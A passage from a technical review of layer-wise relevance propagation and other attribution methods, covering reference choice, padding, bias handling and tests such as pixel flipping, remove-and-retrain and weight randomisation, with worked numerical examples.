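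They concluded that an explanation is unreliable if it changes under a shift that the network cancels out. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) instead treat explanations with different references as answers to different questions. They trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature, with natural year-to-year fluctuations removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. For a simulated map of 2022, it predicted 15.4 °C. They explained this prediction with two methods that let the user set the reference.

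With a reference map of 0 °C everywhere, most of the attribution fell between 55°S and 55°N, where the Earth stores most of its heat. When the reference was instead the average map for 1850–1880, for which the network predicted 14.1 °C, the attributions explained a warming of 1.3 °C. The Himalayas stood out, although they had mattered little with the first reference. Both answers are correct, which favours the second view. But that view helps only users who know which question they have asked, and Mamalakis and colleagues point out that LRP uses a zero reference unless someone modifies it. The map of zeros resembled nothing in their data, and if the maps had been in kelvins, a zero reference would have meant an Earth at absolute zero.

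Standardising the inputs removes the dependence on units. It subtracts each variable's training mean and divides by its standard deviation, so 26.85 °C and 300 K become the same number. The mean state becomes the reference, so relevance depends on the training sample. If the mean temperature was 15 °C, the 26.85 °C in the example receives 1.185. With a tropical sample that has a mean of 27 °C, it receives −0.015, even for a network that computes the same function.

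The mean state may also be physically impossible. Suppose a network takes wind direction as a sine and a cosine, and the wind blows equally often from every direction. Both means are zero, but the squares of a sine and cosine always add up to 1, so no wind direction matches this mean. Higgs and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Lorenz-63 system. In raw coordinates, the zero reference is a state the system never visits, and standardising replaces it with the mean, which may not be realisable either. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when the mean is used as its reference.

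Standardised inputs, which can be negative, cause another problem for LRP-γ and LRP-αβ because these rules assume positive inputs, as Samek and colleagues warn. Suppose two inputs are both −2 and have weights of 0.5 and −1, so that they contribute −1 and 2 to a sum of 1. LRP-γ increases the positive weight, which here produces the negative contribution. At γ = 0.9, that contribution becomes −1.9 and the sum, which is the denominator, falls to 0.1. The inputs then receive −19 and 20 times the neuron's relevance.

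A hidden zero is likely if a variable has a large relevance that hardly varies between cases. For example, temperature in kelvins receives 27.3 at the freezing point and 30 on the warm day. A large bias relevance with the opposite sign is further evidence. LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ all have this weakness because they use the input's value. The w-squared rule uses only the weights, but these depend on the size of the unit. It gives humidity 4% of the relevance if the input is a percentage and 99.8% if it is a fraction, because the weight rises from 0.02 to 2. The z-B rule avoids both problems if the user converts the permitted range along with the values.

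A zero reference is a good choice for some inputs. Samek and colleagues argue that if an input measures how strongly a feature is present, it should count only when the feature is there. This reasoning suits pixel brightness, particle counts and concentrations, for which zero means absence, but not an angle or a Celsius temperature.

### Padding and missing values

Zero is also the usual filler for empty slots, and its relevance depends on whether the user inserts it before or after standardising the inputs. Suppose a model has two track slots and outputs 0.01 times the total energy of the tracks in an event. One slot holds a track with an energy of 100, and the other is empty. Each slot has a training mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, so standardising turns 100 into 2 and 0 into −2. The model then needs a weight of 0.25 on each slot and a bias of 1 to compute the same function.

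| Coding | Relevance of the track | Relevance of the empty slot | Bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw energies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zeros inserted before standardising | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Zeros inserted after standardising | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the empty slot has as much relevance as the real track, with the opposite sign. The −0.5 is the difference between an empty slot and an average track. With sixty slots and twelve tracks of energy 100, the empty slots would receive −24 in total for an output of 12.

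The third row gives the padding no relevance but changes its meaning. *Path Imputation Strategies for Signature Models of Irregular Time Series* (2020) notes that filling a gap with zero in standardised data is the same as filling it with the mean. The model therefore treats the empty slot as a track with an energy of 50, and its output rises to 1.5. A network trained on this coding would have different weights, but it would still need another input to distinguish an empty slot from an average track.

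Some systems mark missing data with a special number. *RITA* (2023), a transformer for time series, scales all measurements to be non-negative and uses −1 for missing ones. If the weight is −0.5, this marker contributes 0.5 and receives positive relevance even under α1β0, as if it were a real measurement that supported the prediction. The score may still be worth investigating, because the fact that a value is missing can be informative. For example, doctors might order a blood test only for patients they are worried about.

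A third option is to estimate the missing values. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational-Recurrent Imputation Network for Clinical Time Series* (2020) applied LRP to hospital data filled in this way, and found that highly uncertain estimates tended to receive low relevance. This is reassuring, since the network was meant to use the uncertainty. But a doctor could easily mistake the relevance of an estimate for the relevance of a measurement.

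LRP-0 has the opposite fault because it can never give relevance to a zero input, even when the zero matters. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, call this being "ignorant to zero input". They trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames covered more of a picture, with values of 1 for frame pixels and 0 for the background. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and corrected the biases, as Kindermans and colleagues had done. With the frame pixels now at zero, most versions of LRP highlighted only the edges of the frames and gave the frames themselves no relevance, although the network had only their areas to compare. A new network trained on the shifted pictures gave very similar results.

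*Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018) explains a network that uses a grid of atom densities to score how a small molecule binds to a protein. Large parts of the grid can be zero, and these zeros represent a real substance, the surrounding solvent. The paper introduces a variant called conserved LRP to keep relevance from getting lost or growing without limit where activations are zero.

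The z-B and w-squared rules can assign relevance to zeros directly. Suppose energies range from 0 to 200, and a neuron computes 0.3 times the energy in one slot minus 0.3 times the energy in another. If the first slot holds a track with energy 100 and the second is empty, the result is 30. LRP-0 gives the slots relevances of 30 and 0. The w-squared rule gives them 15 each. The z-B rule gives them 10 and 20, because a track in the second slot could have lowered the result by up to 60. Giving relevance to the empty slot makes sense if its being empty is evidence, for instance because one kind of particle jet has fewer tracks. But if the slot is empty in every event, its relevance of 20 has no useful meaning.

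The flat rule also assigns relevance to zero-valued inputs. In the frames experiment, using it in the lowest layers made the heatmap insensitive to the shift but also coarser. The heatmap's correlation with the correct answer was about 0.7, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for the same combination of rules without the flat rule.

Relevance on padding is easy to detect if the user records which slots were empty and adds up their relevance separately. Using a different filler and adjusting the biases to compensate shows how much of that relevance comes from how the empty slots are coded.

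### Inputs that the function ignores

An input can receive relevance even if changing it never changes the output. For positive inputs, the following network simply returns x₁:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2) = x_1.$$

At (1, 1) the hidden neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. LRP-0 assigns these neurons relevances of 2 and −1. The first neuron passes 1 to each input, and the second passes −1 to x₂. The two contributions to x₂ cancel, so it correctly receives zero relevance.

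Under α1β0, the second neuron receives no relevance because its contribution to the output is negative. The first neuron receives all the relevance and divides it equally between the inputs, so x₂ receives 1/2, with no negative relevance from the second neuron to offset it. LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives an intermediate result. It doubles the first neuron's contribution to 4 and leaves the second's at −1, so the neurons receive 4/3 and −1/3. The inputs then receive 2/3 and 1/3.

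The error grows with the size of the ignored input:

| Rule in both layers | x₁, x₂ at (1, 1) | x₁, x₂ at (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 0.71, 0.07 | 0.78, 0.02 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.36, 0.64 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| α1β0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |

A physicist who saw 90% of the relevance on x₂ might look for a confounder or a suppressor, but neither exists here. If the network computed ReLU(x₁) directly, x₂ would receive no relevance under any of these rules. The example therefore violates implementation invariance, since both networks compute the same function.

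In ReLU networks, LRP-0 assigns zero relevance to an ignored input because it equals input times gradient, and the gradient for that input is zero. This guarantee fails when transformers multiply activations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* proves that AttnLRP's rules for such products violate implementation invariance.

Rao and colleagues built their cancelling paths on purpose, but training may also produce them when inputs are correlated, because the network can then reach the same prediction in many ways. In a collider study covered later, LRP-γ assigned more relevance to one of several correlated inputs than to the others. Cancelling paths typically produce a score that is large under α1β0 or LRP-γ but vanishes under LRP-0. A user can confirm this by varying the input over its whole range, since a small change may not affect the output even if the input matters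 elsewhere in its range.

The rules at fault have advantages in deep networks. In a second experiment, Mamalakis and colleagues explained a network that counts atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour. This network was almost twice as deep as the one for frames, and its LRP-0 heatmaps were too noisy to support any firm conclusion. The α1β0 rule had given smooth heatmaps in the frames experiment, but it gave circles and squares the same sign even though they were evidence for opposite answers.

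Binder and colleagues prove that the relevances under α1β0 stay between zero and the output, however large the weights are. For gradients, the corresponding limit grows with the size of the weights in every layer. When they compared heatmaps averaged over 25 noisy copies of each image, with equal scaling, the distance between averages was 2.2 to 3.3 times as large for the squared gradient as for α1β0, depending on the network. But they say that the same independence from the weights explains why LRP heatmaps change little when someone randomises a network's upper layers. The heatmaps therefore can't explain much about those layers.

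Samek and colleagues defend the preference for positive contributions by arguing that the effect of a single pixel is often hard to determine, so it is more useful to assign relevance to a group of pixels. This works for images because relevance that spreads to a neighbouring pixel usually stays on the same object. In a table of measurements, the neighbouring column may hold a different quantity, so the case for these rules is much weaker.

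The next table shows which rules can have the problems described so far. The last column assumes a ReLU network with LRP-0 in the layers above.

| Rule in the first layer | Affected by moving an input's zero | Affected by rescaling an input | Can give relevance to a zero | Can give relevance to an ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| LRP-ε | Yes | No | No | Yes, usually little |
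| LRP-γ, α1β0 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| z-B, with converted range | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| w-squared | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flat | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Biases and stabilisers

Rules also differ in how they treat a bias's share of the output. For example, a linear temperature forecast with standardised inputs predicts 2.9 degrees on an average day, which is its bias. Today, pressure adds 0.2 and humidity subtracts 0.1, so the forecast is 3 degrees.

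| Treatment | Pressure | Humidity | Not assigned to an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1, bias left out | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| α1β0, bias in the denominator | 0.19 | 0 | 2.81 |
| α1β0, bias left out | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-0, bias split equally between the inputs | 1.65 | 1.35 | 0 |

The first row is the easiest to interpret. Most of the forecast is the same every day, and the inputs explain the small amount that is particular to today. Leaving out the bias distributes all 3 degrees among the inputs, which multiplies their scores by 30. It can also reverse the signs. If pressure adds 0.1 degrees tomorrow and humidity subtracts 0.2, the forecast is 2.8 degrees, but pressure receives a score of −2.8 and humidity receives 5.6.

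Leaving biases out conserves relevance exactly, and Binder and colleagues set biases to zero in the backward pass for their experiments with LRP-αβ. But as the table shows, pressure can then receive all 3 degrees under α1β0, even though it contributed only 0.2.

Another approach is to control the biases themselves. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a recommendation to keep all biases zero or negative, which prevents them from receiving a positive share of the relevance. Merging batch normalisation into a layer can make a bias positive again. If a neuron's sum has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, normalising it adds 2 to the bias, before any learned shift.

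*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) points out that the stabiliser ε may be too weak when huge contributions nearly cancel and leave the neuron's output close to zero. For example, contributions of 100 and −99.9 add up to 0.1. If the neuron has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives its inputs 1,000 and −999. With ε = 0.1, they receive 500 and −499.5, which is still far too much. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) recommends a small ε, and *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers* (2020) warns that a large one can absorb some of the relevance.

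This loss can make a meaningless variable look more important, because ε removes more relevance from neurons with small sums. Suppose two neurons each have a relevance of 1. One has a sum of 0.1 and depends only on a physical variable. The other has a sum of 10 and depends only on a variable without physical meaning. With ε = 0.1, the physical variable receives 0.5 and the meaningless one receives 0.99. If the user converts these scores to percentages, the meaningless variable's share rises from 50% to 66%, although its score has fallen slightly.

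However, ε suppresses relevance that is often noise. Samek and colleagues also argue that LRP-ε compares the actual input with a better reference point than LRP-0 does, because the point is closer to that input.

The user can detect these effects by adding up the relevance in every layer before converting anything to percentages. If the absolute total drops at one layer, ε or the biases there absorbed the difference. If the totals agree but some inputs have large scores of opposite sign, like the 6 and −3 above, the rule may have left out a bias, or the contributions to a neuron may nearly cancel. To tell which, the user can put the biases back into the denominator, which removes the large scores only in the first case.

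## Testing an explanation against the model

A user who has only the trained network and its data can still test a relevance score. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers have trusted explanations because they look right, and ask for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For example, "the angle φ₁ matters" is too vague to test, but a user can test whether replacing φ₁ with its value from another collision changes the classifier's score by at least a tenth.

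The conservation sum and a comparison of rules are sensible first checks because they take seconds and catch errors that would spoil every later test. Removing inputs, with or without retraining, then tests the score of a particular variable. Randomising the weights and disturbing the input come last because they mostly test the propagation rule.

### The conservation sum

The user adds the relevance of the inputs to the relevance absorbed by the biases and the stabiliser ε, and compares the total with the output. In the worked network, LRP-ε passes (3.38 + 0.62 = 4), but LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 fails because its total is 6, not 4. A pass shows that the software neither lost nor added relevance, for instance by skipping a layer it has no rule for.

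The sum can't show that the relevance reached the right variables, because it stays the same if a programmer mixes up two columns of a table. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used α1β0, which conserves relevance in a network without biases, to explain two of VGG-16's scores for the same picture, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1 and measured a difference of only 0.000371 in the L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences. Heatmaps this similar can't explain why the network favours one animal over the other, even if both add up correctly.

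### Agreement across rules

The next step is to compute the relevances with a second rule and compare the signed values. Higgs and colleagues did this for their Lorenz-63 network, with 4,500 scores per method (500 states, three inputs and three outputs). LRP-ε and LRP-γ each had a correlation of 0.95 with input times gradient. α1β0 had a correlation of only 0.68, or 0.50 when they ignored the signs, even though they applied that rule in only one layer and used LRP-ε in all the others.

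If the rules disagree about a variable, as they do about x₂ in the worked network, the user can't interpret its score without first justifying the choice of rule. If they agree, the score isn't specific to one rule, but they may agree only because the rules are so similar. LRP-0, LRP-ε with a small ε and LRP-γ with a small γ are almost the same calculation, so a correlation of 0.95 between their scores is weak confirmation. All three also measure a temperature from zero, so they can all give it a huge score when it is in kelvins. Integrated Gradients with a realistic reference is a more independent comparison.

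### Pixel flipping and its variants

Pixel flipping removes the inputs in order of relevance, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. With $d_k$ for the output after $k$ removals out of $K$, the usual summary is the average height of this deletion curve:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{d_{k-1}+d_k}{2}.$$

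In the worked network, setting x₁ to zero and then x₂ takes the output from 4 to 1 to 0. The area under the curve of output against the fraction of variables removed is then 1.5. The opposite order takes the output from 4 to 5 to 0, and the area is 3.5. A variant called insertion starts from an empty input and adds the variables back, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

Only the order of the scores affects these curves. Infidelity, another measure, also uses their size. It is the average squared gap between the change in output that the explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

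$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is the amount subtracted from each input and $\phi$ is the attribution per unit of input. When the user removes one whole input, the predicted drop in the output is that input's relevance. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, and removing x₂ raises it by 1. LRP-0 predicts a drop of 5 and a rise of 1, so if both removals are equally likely, its infidelity is (2² + 0²)/2 = 2.

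| Rule in the first layer | x₁, x₂ | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5, −1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.5 | 4, 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.67, 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| α1β0 | 3, 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| w-squared | 1.4, 2.6 | 3.5 | 7.76 |

The deletion test rules out the w-squared rule but can't distinguish between the other four, which differ on whether x₂ raised the output, lowered it or had no effect. Infidelity distinguishes between some of them, but LRP-0 and α1β0 still score the same.

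Two further measures start from a small set of inputs that an explanation picks out as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the user removes that set, and should be high. Sufficiency is the fall when the user keeps only that set, and should be low. Suppose a network takes readings from two identical thermometers and a humidity sensor. It outputs 0.9, of which 0.6 needs at least one thermometer and 0.3 needs the humidity sensor. One explanation picks the first thermometer and another picks the humidity sensor:

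| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First thermometer | 0 | 0.3 |
| Humidity sensor | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness favours the humidity sensor because the second thermometer makes up for the loss of the first, whereas sufficiency favours the thermometer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that users must justify their choice of measure by what the explanation claims and what it is for. Comprehensiveness is the relevant measure for a physicist who wants to know whether a network depends on a physically meaningless variable, though a duplicate variable can hide the dependence.

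Results also vary between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested two other attribution methods on tabular data, scoring them with a rank correlation that is about 0 for random attributions. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored 0.626 on house prices and 0.290 on wine quality. LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, scored 0.711 and 0.313. A method that does well on one dataset is therefore still worth testing on another.

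### Physically impossible inputs

Removing a variable means replacing it with some other value, which may produce a state that can't occur. Suppose the temperature is 25 °C and the dew point, at which the air's moisture starts to condense, is 18 °C. If the user replaces the temperature with its average of 10 °C, the dew point is 8 degrees above the temperature, so the air would contain far more moisture than it can hold. The training data contained no such states, so the network's output may be arbitrary. A large change in the output therefore doesn't prove that the network relied on the temperature.

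Images have the same problem. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that blanking out part of a tissue slide creates artefacts that don't resemble tissue and distort the attribution. Blurring is less disruptive but leaves some of the information in place, as *IBO* (2024) points out. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution methods with random noise and found that the output falls both because informative pixels are lost and because the isolated holes form an unnatural pattern. An explanation whose top pixels are scattered can therefore score well because of the holes, even if those pixels are uninformative.

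One remedy is to perturb related variables together. The user can replace the temperature and dew point with a pair of values from another day. *LAYER* (2025), a study of images from people with low back pain, removes and inserts whole tissue layers instead of single pixels. In the Higgs example, the user can shift every azimuthal angle in a collision by the same amount, which produces another possible collision. If the output changes, the classifier is using the absolute direction.

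When the temperature and the dew point are changed as a group, the test can't show how much of the effect comes from each, and their new values may still conflict with a variable outside the group, such as rainfall.

### Why a suppressor passes

Realistic replacements don't solve every problem, because pixel flipping credits any variable that the network needs, including a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues calculate this for their Gaussian model, in which x₁ contains the class (1 or −1) plus noise, and x₂ contains only related noise. They remove a variable by setting its weight to zero, and measure the increase in the mean squared error between the output and the class:

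$$e_1 = 2\alpha - \alpha^2 + \alpha^2 s_1^2(2c^2 - 1), \qquad e_2 = \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2.$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before. For variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, α is 0.703 and the errors are:

| Variables in use | Mean squared error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.23 | none |
| x₂ only | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| x₁ only | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Removing the suppressor more than doubles the error, because the noise it cancelled comes back. A common alternative, permutation importance, shuffles a variable's values between cases instead. This increases the error by 1.91 for x₁ and 0.51 for x₂. The increase for x₂, the suppressor, is exactly twice the increase from removing it, because the shuffled values add new noise and also fail to cancel the old noise.

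These tests work as intended, because the classifier does depend on x₂. An explanation that ranks x₂ second is faithful to the classifier, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that x₂ is related to the class.

### Removal with retraining

Another way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this "remove and retrain" (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They rank the inputs by an explanation, remove the top share throughout the dataset, train a network from scratch and measure its accuracy, repeating the training five times for each setting. On artificial data with known informative variables, accuracy did not fall until removal reached 75% and began to include those variables.

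If the accuracy falls, the removed inputs held information that the remaining ones could not replace. If it doesn't, the explanation may have rated unimportant inputs as important, or the remaining inputs may hold the same information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When the pixels were selected using Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, the retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

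ROAR can't show which variables the original network uses, because it tests a retrained one. A network for superconductors might rely on the mean atomic mass, but a network retrained without that variable could use the nearly identical geometric mean and be just as accurate. Similarly, the jet network depended on the track-quality tag, but a version retrained without the tag did about as well. ROAR also rates suppressors as important, because a network retrained without one is less accurate.

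The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the object's class. If an explanation always removes the outline of the object, the hole has the shape of the object, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced a method called ROAD that fills the holes with noisy estimates, which are much harder to tell from original pixels. The results with and without retraining then agreed well enough to skip the retraining. But the 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry heatmaps. This bias matters for images and maps, but not for a table of unrelated columns, which has no neighbouring pixels to blur. For a table, a user can retrain the network several times without the suspicious column and compare the accuracy.

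### Randomising the weights

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of image networks layer by layer, from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Heatmaps from plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, did not change when the weights were randomised.

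Input times gradient equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network. When its scores kept their signs, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, the heatmaps still resembled each other, because the input is a factor in every score. Suppose a linear model has inputs of 20 and 1, and its two weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution. The first input has the larger absolute relevance 97% of the time, although the model has learned nothing. A variable without physical meaning can therefore receive a high score just because its values are large.

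#### The matrix argument

Adebayo and colleagues did not report a failure for LRP, but Sixt and colleagues found that several of its rules fail, and gave a mathematical reason. Under α1β0, each neuron divides its relevance into fractions that are never negative and add up to 1. The fractions for a layer form a matrix, and the backward pass multiplies the relevance by one such matrix after another. As a small example, let every layer have two neurons and the same matrix:

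$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. Now let the explanation of class A start with all its relevance on the first neuron, and that of class B with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
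| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

The difference between the classes shrinks by 70% in every layer because each step takes averages, and averages lie closer together than the numbers averaged. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank 1, so all its columns are multiples of one column. Relevance then reaches the inputs in the same proportions wherever it started, and the upper layers can change only the overall size and sign of the explanation. Sixt and colleagues prove this for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

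Negative fractions can prevent the loss of information. If each neuron passed 150% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and −50% to the other, the difference between the classes would double in every layer, which can also amplify noise.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by putting two different sets of random relevance into an upper layer, propagating both downwards and calculating their cosine similarity. The cosine similarity is 1 when two sets have the same proportions. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, it reached at least 0.99 for every method of this kind except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a related method with a chosen reference. Even α2β1, which has some negative fractions, converged. In a network with only six layers, the median for α1β0 was above 0.999999.

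They also compared the heatmaps for the correct class with those for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. Combining LRP-0 in the dense layers with LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers helped only partly. On VGG-16, the upper layers could make whole regions brighter or darker but couldn't highlight different details within them.

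Dense layers, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, converge faster than convolutional ones. Networks for tables of measurements usually consist of dense layers, so α1β0 is risky for them.

#### The reply

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several developers of LRP, described a contradiction between two tests of explanations in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They tested faithfulness on three image networks by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 images with blurred copies. Several versions of LRP, and Guided Backpropagation, clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. Under weight randomisation, however, LRP and Guided Backpropagation scored worse than the other three.

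They trace this to two flaws in the randomisation test. The first is that noise improves the score. SSIM depends on the covariance between two heatmaps, which is zero when both are unrelated random noise, so a method that produced only noise would get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

The second flaw is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If an input doesn't affect the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the output of the whole network, whatever the weights above. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder, Weber and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

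Large activations also tend to remain influential. If two equally large groups of neurons have random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as high as the other's, the weaker group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger group only about 3% of the time.

Binder, Weber and colleagues still accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights changes an explanation, but can't rank the methods that pass. In their preprint they wrote of the test's "inadequacy" for ranking, while in the version published in 2023 they wrote more mildly that it "can be overinterpreted" as a primary criterion.

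Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, show that the test's outcome depends on the task. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks they designed with several objects in each picture. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that an explanation may wrongly fail the test when the randomised model still makes meaningful predictions.

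#### Revised tests, and what survives

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revised versions of the test. One of them, the smooth version, randomises layers from the bottom up and averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. This made gradient methods look worse and hardly affected α1β0, as expected if the criticism is right. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only around a tenth of the gap.

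The efficient version of the model parameter randomisation test randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the explanation rises, so it needs no similarity score. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

This criticism invalidates the rankings from the original test, but not the matrix argument. Sixt and colleagues showed the problem without random weights, by comparing heatmaps for two classes in a trained network. Noise can make two heatmaps look more different, but it can't make them nearly identical. The classes share lower layers, which justifies some similarity between their heatmaps, but hardly an SSIM close to 1.

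The good occlusion results for LRP are compatible with this. When a picture contains only one object, a heatmap can highlight it, and so do well when the user blurs that object, without distinguishing between classes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets these heatmaps as showing the input information that the network uses, not as scoring the inputs. On that view, a high α1β0 score on a meaningless variable would be a reason to investigate the variable, but not evidence that it raised the output.

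The test remains useful as a pass-or-fail check. The user can randomise every layer, confirm that the outputs have changed, and compare signed relevances, averaged over noisy copies, from before and after. If the suspicious variable keeps its score, the score can't come from anything the network learned. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one such check. A quicker way to check the upper layers is to replace their relevance with random numbers and see whether the proportions at the inputs change.

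### Stability under small changes

For the last test, the user makes changes to the input no larger than the measurement error, recomputes the relevances and records the largest difference. For example, when Gibaru and Nyiri disturbed images slightly, the LRP-0 heatmap changed more than ten times as much as the heatmaps from the other rules. If the explanation passes, measurement error alone can't have produced the score.

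The worked network fails this test under LRP-0 where its two inputs are almost equal:

| x₁, x₂ | Output | LRP-0 | α1β0 in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01, 1 | 1.525 | 2.525, −1 | 0.525, 1 |
| 0.99, 1 | 1.495 | 0.495, 1 | 0.495, 1 |

A change of 0.02 in x₁ barely affects the output but reverses the sign of x₂'s relevance under LRP-0. The sign reverses because the hidden unit h₁ switches off when x₁ falls below x₂, and raising x₂ then raises the output instead of lowering it. The α1β0 scores are stable because the rule leaves out the negative connection, so they do not reflect this change in the network's behaviour. Stability alone does not show that an explanation is accurate, because one that gave every input the same relevance would be even more stable.

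Stability therefore means little without a faithfulness test on the same explanations. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests both properties on images. It certifies which pixels keep their attribution under any perturbation up to a fixed size, then deletes those pixels and measures how much the network's confidence falls. At the input layer, confidence fell most steeply after the first deletion for LRP and for RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image. These two methods also had the best overall balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. At the final layer, some methods that located the object poorly also did well on deletion, probably because their grid-like heatmaps left artefacts that disrupted the prediction.

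## Testing an explanation against a known answer

The tests so far can show that a relevance score is wrong, but not what the right score is. Nobody knows the right score for real data. A network trained on photographs of birds may use the background, so an outline of the bird is not a reliable standard, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks in which they decide what the target depends on, train a network on the task, and compare its explanation with the dependencies they chose.

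Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish a known answer about the data from a known answer about the model. The first is the set of variables that determine the target, and the second is the set that influence the prediction, even if the network learned the wrong ones. Most benchmarks use an answer about the data to judge explanations of the model. This is fair only if the network has learned the task almost perfectly, as Mamalakis and colleagues point out. Their network for comparing circular and square frames was right more than 99% of the time. With a badly trained network, an explanation could score poorly even if it described the network correctly.

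Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this requirement by measuring the model directly. In artificial pictures of birds, for example, a researcher can redraw a bird without its wings and use the drop in the class score as the importance of the wings. Unlike blanking out pixels, redrawing leaves no unnatural hole. But the measured importance still depends on a convention, because the effects of removing inputs need not add up to the output, as the worked network showed.

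### Known locations in images

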